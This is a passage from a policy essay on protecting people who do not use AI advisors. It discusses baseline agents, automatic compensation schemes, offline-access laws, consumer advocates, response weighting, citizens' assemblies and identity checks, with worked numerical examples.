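Access to public services depends on rules about who qualifies, but the result of a negotiation also depends on how good the other side's agent is. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines AI agents negotiating constantly for everyone. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out that neighbours could settle many conflicts by making a deal if bargaining cost them nothing. For example, agents for a bar and the people living above it could agree on a price for quiet nights.

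People without a good agent would do badly in such a world, so Krier suggests a baseline service for everyone. Sharp and colleagues discuss universal access to agents with a minimum standard of quality. Another possibility is to match agents only with others of similar capability. Pattison and colleagues mention both the baseline service and matching, but doubt there is an easy solution.

A simple model of a contest shows what each could achieve. Suppose each side's share of the surplus is

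quality of its own help ÷ combined quality of both sides' help

and a person negotiating alone counts as 1.

| Person's help | Other side's help | Person's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | Premium agent (6) | 14% |
| Baseline agent (3) | Premium agent (6) | 33% |
| Baseline agent (3) | Improved premium agent (12) | 20% |
| Baseline agent (3) | Matched agent (3) | 50% |

The baseline agent more than doubles the person's share, but much of that gain disappears if premium agents improve and the baseline doesn't. A government would have to keep upgrading the service, and budgets seldom keep pace with AI. Even an outdated baseline is better than no agent in this model, since an unaided person facing the improved agent would get only 8%.

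Matching keeps the shares equal however good the best agents become, but it is hard to arrange. An online marketplace could require everyone to use agents of the same grade, but a tenant can't choose a landlord by the quality of the landlord's software, and a landlord has no reason to agree to use a worse agent. Agents would also be hard to grade, because even the leading companies' best models differ a lot as bargainers, and people who write better instructions get better results from the same model. Matching also can't help people who refuse to use any agent.

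### Dependence, funding and upkeep

As AI help becomes routine, clients and advisers could both come to rely on it too heavily. In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers who had agreed with the chatbot more often were slightly more likely to agree with it again, whether or not it was right. New staff who learn the rules from a chatbot may never know them well enough to notice an error. An advice centre that hires fewer experts because it has AI would also struggle if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the product.

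Many tools for the public never get that far. Grants tend to pay for building new tools and run out before those tools have regular users, while governments often prefer to buy from large suppliers they already know. AI companies have begun to provide some of the missing support. Besides Google's grant to Nava, Anthropic is working with the non-profit Code for America (2026) on tools that help caseworkers answer policy questions, check documents and write to people in plain language. These partnerships provide money and expertise that small charities lack, but the companies can end them when their priorities change.

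A benefits tool also needs upkeep for as long as people use it, because the rules keep changing. Hagan and Al Haider's readiness test for legal tools checks whether people who aren't engineers can update the legal content after the builders have left. If they can't, the tool will keep giving last year's income limit in the same confident tone, and a client who never sees the screen will have no way of knowing that the figure is out of date.

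## Protecting people who never use AI advisors

Correcting an outdated income limit in a benefits tool helps only the people who ask it about the benefit. Institutions can help people who never ask by changing their own procedures, so that what people get depends less on whether they ask and how well they write. For example, a company can pay what it owes without waiting for a claim, and a council can seek out residents who would never have written in. These changes also work for people who object to AI.

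### Paying people who don't claim

When a broadband engineer in Britain misses an appointment, most customers automatically get £32.31. They also get £10.34 for each day a repair is late and £6.46 for each day they wait for a new service to start, according to ISPreview (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, launched the scheme in April 2019. Joining is voluntary, but by 2020 the participating providers served about 80% of customers.

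Before the scheme, all providers paid a total of about £8m every six months for these problems, according to Ofcom's *Improving compensation for landline and broadband customers* (2020). In the second half of 2019, five providers alone paid £20.7m. The scheme also set minimum payments, so part of the increase may come from larger payments rather than from more people being paid. In 2024, providers paid over £63m in about a million payments. That is roughly four times the old rate, but less than half the £142m Ofcom originally forecast, according to ITPro's *Ofcom reveals automatic compensation for ripped-off broadband customers*. Better service may explain some of the shortfall, since providers save money by turning up on time.

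Automatic payment also ends a subsidy from eligible customers who don't claim to those who do. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000 customers have a fault worth £30 in compensation, and the provider covers the cost by raising everyone's bill. If only 50 of them claim, bills rise by £1.50, so each claimant gains £28.50 and the other 50 each lose £1.50. If the provider pays all 100 automatically, bills rise by £3 and each of them gains £27. This leaves each claimant £1.50 worse off than before, and each person who would not have claimed £28.50 better off.

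The scheme works best where the provider already knows what went wrong. It knows when its engineer missed an appointment, but a customer whose connection fails still has to report it before the payments start. After paying for 30 days, a provider can give 30 days' notice that it will stop, but it must then take reasonable steps to offer a suitable alternative. Ofcom explains that customers who don't get what they are due under the scheme have to complain, so those who never complain are left unprotected.

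Governments could pay some benefits in the same way. In the Pennsylvania trial, the state could have automatically enrolled everyone on its list of people who probably qualified for food benefits, including the 70% who never called. But the state rejected about one in five applications, and if a similar share of people on the list didn't qualify, they would have been paid by mistake. Asking for the money back could cause hardship. Automatic payment is therefore easier for a benefit that depends only on age than for one that depends on income, rent and who else lives in the house. For the second kind, an office could send a completed form for the person to check and sign.

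Institutions could also correct errors automatically for everyone affected. If one owner's appeal shows that the assessor overvalued every house on a street, the assessor could correct all the valuations. In the earlier example of 100 equal homes, extending the 10% cut from half the owners to all of them would return every tax bill to $1,000. A bank that refunds a mistaken fee to one customer could search its records for others who paid it.

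However, such a rule gives institutions more reason to fight the first claim. A bank that owes one customer $30 will usually just pay. If admitting the mistake means refunding 10,000 customers, the bank has $300,000 at stake, and a good lawyer is worth the cost. The rule may therefore need a regulator or ombudsman who can order the wider correction without relying on the first customer to win a hard case.

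### A right to deal with a person

Even with automatic payment, people need to ask questions, report changes and dispute decisions. *The Right to Remain Offline in the Digital Transformation Era* (Dao, 2026) describes an emerging right to exercise other rights and meet everyday obligations without having to use the internet. Belgium has taken steps towards writing such a right into law.

In Brussels, a law from early 2024 lets public bodies put all their services online but requires them to keep a physical reception, a telephone service and contact by post. Several associations and two trade unions asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the exceptions to this requirement. The court rejected the challenge but read the exceptions narrowly (Cour constitutionnelle, *Arrêt 126/2025*, 2025). A public body may replace one of the three channels only with something that is also non-digital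 and at least as good, such as a travelling office. It can't drop the guarantee by claiming that it is a disproportionate burden.

The favourable interpretation did not itself open any counters, so after the ruling Lire et Écrire, a Belgian literacy organisation, called on municipalities in Brussels to obey the law by improving access to their counters and telephone services.

Belgium's federal rule is weaker. In October 2025 the government approved a draft amendment to the law on public websites that would require every federal service to keep at least one non-digital channel at no extra cost, according to news.belgium.be's *Obligation de mise à disposition d’un moyen de communication non numérique* (2025). Campaigners had asked for three channels. Having only one can exclude people, since a deaf person can't use a telephone line and someone who struggles to read gets little use from a postal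 address. In July 2026 the lower house of parliament passed what appears to be the same amendment by 134 votes to none, according to La Chambre's *Votes propositions et projets de loi* (2026).

A federal ministry was to monitor compliance and publish the results in an annual report, according to The Brussels Times' *Citizens must also be able to physically contact government, says Minister*. The report may embarrass a department that doesn't answer its phone, but it won't help someone who can't get through before a deadline. Extending the deadline whenever the offline channel fails would protect that person better.

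*The EU is digital by default, but human by right* (Prajapati, 2026) describes other approaches. Denmark makes online self-service compulsory in many areas but exempts people who can't manage it. In Spain, a 78-year-old retired doctor who had struggled to get counter service at his bank started a petition in 2022, and more than 600,000 people signed it. A law followed in December 2025 that gives customers of large firms the right to ask for a person, but it doesn't cover the state. Every EU country must offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. EU rules make the wallet voluntary and forbid penalising people who don't use it, but they don't guarantee that a human will be available instead.

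Like a benefit that people must claim, the Danish exemption helps only those who know about it and ask for it. An exemption only for people who are offline would also miss most of those who struggle, since about 4% of Europeans have never used the internet, while 40% lack basic digital skills.

Most of these laws are too new to show whether people who go to a counter get as good a result as people who apply online. They guarantee offline access but include few rules about what happens next. A tenant who can telephone the tribunal may still not know what evidence to mention, while the landlord's AI advisor has prepared a full case. The official could reduce this disadvantage by asking both sides the same questions, such as what similar flats cost and what repairs are outstanding, instead of relying on what each side thinks to send in.

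### Advocates for people who don't take part

Some decisions are too technical for most people to influence, even with an official's help by telephone. In the United States, an electricity company that wants to raise its prices usually has to justify the increase to a state commission. State legislatures concluded that individual customers couldn't realistically take part in such complicated proceedings, according to *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, a guide from NCEP, a council of state electricity officials. Since the 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates to argue for customers. The advocates can see the company's evidence, call their own witnesses and appeal to the courts.

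In 2006 the electricity company Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois regulators for another $337 million a year, including an 11% return on shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents consumers, hired an expert who used a different method and calculated a much lower return. The regulators allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% their own staff had recommended. They could not simply ignore the expert, because courts can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence.

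Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined all 1,349 major reviews of electricity prices between 1980 and 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed companies a return about 0.45 percentage points lower, although other versions of the estimate range from about 0.3 to 0.8. For an average company, 0.45 points came to $7.9 million a year, while a typical advocate's office cost $1 million to $2 million. Companies in states with advocates were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a price review in a given year, perhaps because they put off asking for increases.

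If a company spread that $7.9 million evenly among its customers, a household would save only about $6 a year. Fremeth and colleagues found that households saved more, about $42 a year or 3.6% of the bill, from how commissions divided costs between households and businesses. The total to be divided is fixed, as with property tax, so businesses pay whatever households save. Businesses may pass some of that cost back to households through higher prices.

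The $42 estimate is also less secure than the estimate for returns, which can draw on the many states that created advocates in the 1980s. The $42 estimate compares each state with itself over time, using data from 1990 to 2007. Only Tennessee, California and Wyoming created an advocate in those years, so the estimate depends heavily on those three states.

Another difficulty is that states didn't create advocates at random. Holburn and Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, found that political conditions were a better predictor of which states created them than rising fuel costs were. A legislature that wanted to help consumers may have done so in other ways too. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for the parties in power, whether voters elected the commissioners, and other differences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

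An advocate is especially useful to non-users because customers get the lower bill even if they never heard of the hearing. The same model could work elsewhere. For example, a public tenants' advocate could challenge a large landlord's rent increases for a whole estate, including flats whose tenants would never bring a challenge themselves.

Advocates can have more work than their staff can handle, however. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that advocates now have to cover working groups, task forces and legislative hearings as well as price reviews, while a typical office had only 10 to 15 staff in 2009. If companies use AI to file more and longer submissions, advocates will need AI, more staff or both to keep up. They must also decide whose interests to put first, because low-income households, owners of solar panels and small businesses want different prices. But leaving representation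 to whoever chooses to take part has not worked well either. Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016) found that large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation in the province.

### Extending collective agreements

Workers can also gain from a negotiation they took no part in. In many European countries, a union and an employers' association can agree on pay for a whole industry, and the government can then make the agreement binding on employers who didn't sign it. In France, only about a tenth of employees belong to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees, largely because the labour ministry extends the agreements this way.

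Extending a collective agreement across an industry would limit what an employer could gain by using AI to bargain with each worker separately. Suppose a worker with a good AI advisor gets £15 an hour and a colleague without one gets £12. An industry minimum of £13 raises the colleague's pay and narrows the gap from £3 to £2. Some gap remains because workers can still bargain for more than the minimum.

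The people who sign an agreement may not represent everyone it binds. Large, profitable firms may accept a wage that smaller rivals can't afford, such as £13 when the rivals pay £12, and the rivals' workers may then lose their jobs. Some countries therefore extend an agreement only if the employers who signed it employ a large enough share of the industry's workers. This rule makes the agreement more representative, but it leaves workers unprotected in industries where few employers belong to an association.

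### Weighting the responses

Advocates and unions speak for people who stay silent, but sometimes an institution needs to know what those people actually think. If a consultation hears mostly from AI users, officials can count each non-user's response more heavily. The standard weight is

group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the responses

This weight is the inverse of the representation ratio. If non-users are half the population but send a quarter of the responses, each of their responses counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2, and each response from a user counts as 0.5 ÷ 0.75, or two-thirds. In the earlier example of an unpopular proposal that looked popular, these weights lower the measured support from 57.5% to the correct 45%.

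Weighting becomes unreliable when very few non-users respond, because each one must represent many others. The table illustrates this for 1,000 responses, assuming non-users are half the population and opinion in each group is evenly split. The fourth column gives the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise.

| Responses from non-users | Weight of each non-user | Weight of each user | Equivalent sample | Margin of error (points) |
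|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.67 | 750 | ±4 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.56 | 360 | ±5 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.51 | 40 | ±16 |

In the last row, one non-user who ticks the wrong box moves the result by five percentage points.

These margins are also valid only if the non-users who respond think like those who don't, and weighting can't fix the result if they think differently. Suppose, as in that example, that 70% of users and 20% of all non-users support the proposal, but that 40% of the non-users who respond support it, perhaps because a local group that favours it helped them fill in the form. The weighted result is then 55% in favour instead of 45%, and more responses of the same kind won't correct it. Weighting can even increase the error. If 90% of the non-users who responded were in favour, the raw result would be 75% and the weighted result 80%, which is further from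 the true 45%.

An official also has to know who used AI. If people learn that a non-user's response counts three times as much as a user's, those who used AI have a reason to deny it. Age and education are harder to misreport on a large scale, and officials usually have good population figures for both. AI use varies with both, so weighting responses by age and education would correct part of the imbalance without asking about AI.

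### Asking people at random

Officials can avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to ask. A council that wants to close a library could run an open consultation to collect facts and arguments, and also survey a random sample of residents to find out how many support the closure. It would need to offer the survey on paper or by telephone and follow up with people who don't reply. Otherwise it would again hear mainly from the people most comfortable with forms and websites.

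A survey gets quick answers from people who may have thought little about the subject, whereas a citizens' assembly gives its members time to learn about it. The organisers send invitations at random and choose among the people who accept, so that the members match the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members then hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 ordinary members, recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

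An assembly greatly reduces the advantage of writing well or often. A member who has never used a chatbot has the same vote as one who uses one daily, and can ask an expert to explain something again. Members can still use AI at home to prepare. Confident speakers may also dominate the discussion, so organisers need to make sure everyone gets a turn.

Most people turn down the invitation, though. Suppose a council invites 5,000 AI users and 5,000 non-users, and 4% of the users and 1% of the non-users accept. To fill 100 seats equally, the organisers can take all 50 willing non-users and choose 50 of the 200 willing users. The numbers then match the population, but 99% of the invited non-users did not accept, and the 1% who did may be unusually interested in politics. Paying members, covering childcare and visiting people who don't answer letters can all help more people accept.

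Small numbers are a problem for assemblies too. If 45% of the population supports a proposal, a random group of 100 people will contain a majority in favour about 13% of the time. An assembly is therefore better suited to weighing options and giving reasons than to measuring public support.

### Making everyone vote

Australia has a blunter way to equalise participation. It fines people who don't vote. Its states made voting compulsory at different times, so *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler, 2013) compares states that had already done so with those that had not. Before the change, wealthier citizens voted much more than working-class ones. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of votes and seats by 7 to 10 points.

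Fowler also compared Australia with other rich countries and found that compulsory voting increased spending on pensions. This is the most direct evidence on policy, and it is consistent with the evidence from Brazil's voting machines. However, it is weaker than the evidence on elections, because only one country made the change and something else might have raised pension spending there.

Higher turnout doesn't always have such effects. The World Economic Forum's *The impact of compulsory voting on turnout and policy* (2016) points out that people who vote only because they have to may want much the same things as other voters. It describes a study of Austria, where some states made voting compulsory for part of the postwar period. Turnout rose by about 10 points, but government spending didn't change. The extra voters tended to have little interest in politics and no strong party loyalty.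 In Australia, by contrast, the people who had stayed at home were disproportionately working-class and had a party that wanted their votes. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which unequal participation distorts a decision only if the groups disagree.

Compulsory voting would help some non-users of AI more than others. People with little education often vote less than average, so they would gain influence. Older people, the largest group of non-users, already vote more than the young in most countries, so their share of the vote would fall. Governments also couldn't sensibly extend the requirement to other forms of participation, such as commenting on every planning application.

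### Identity checks and limits on messages

If institutions can't get everyone to take part, they can try to stop a few people from sending hundreds of letters each. An agency could require commenters to prove who they are and accept only one message from each. This would also make it much harder to use other people's names, as someone apparently did in the South Coast campaign. It wouldn't stop an organisation from persuading 20,000 real people to approve ready-made letters, because they would all pass the identity check.

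Identity checks also put off genuine commenters. People who struggle with websites may give up at the login page, and a tenant who wants to report a landlord may not want to give a name. York and Lalwani (2026) raise a similar concern about age checks in *When No ID Means No Internet*, since these can cut off people without identity documents from information online.

Whether a check helps people who don't use AI advisors depends on how many messages it stops and how many people it discourages.

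| Situation | Messages from users | Messages from non-users | Non-users' representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, and users send three each | 300 | 100 | 0.50 |
| One each, and the check deters nobody | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| One each, and the check deters 10% of users and 60% of non-users | 90 | 40 | 0.62 |
| One each, and the check deters 10% of users and 80% of non-users | 90 | 20 | 0.36 |

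The check still does some good in the third row, but in the last row it leaves non-users worse off than the flood of messages did. If users had been sending only one message each, any check that deterred more non-users than users would do harm. An agency should therefore find out whether duplicates or false names are a problem before it asks everyone for identification.

Limits on length are less risky, since they don't require anyone to prove anything. If a tribunal asks each side for a two-page summary, a tenant who writes one page by hand is at less of a disadvantage against an opponent who would otherwise submit 50, and the tribunal gets through its cases faster. It would have to allow more space for complicated disputes and accept supporting documents separately. Limits on frequency need similar exceptions. A rule like the one in California's SB 1159, which protects people's own use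 of AI only if they contact agencies at a fairly ordinary rate, could deny protection to a carer who writes constantly because an agency keeps losing her forms.

An agency that needs to check identities can offer more than one way to do it. A resident could show a document at a library counter, sign a paper letter that staff confirm by post, or ask a charity to vouch for them without passing on their name. All of these take staff time, which the agency would have to provide even when most residents are happy to log in.
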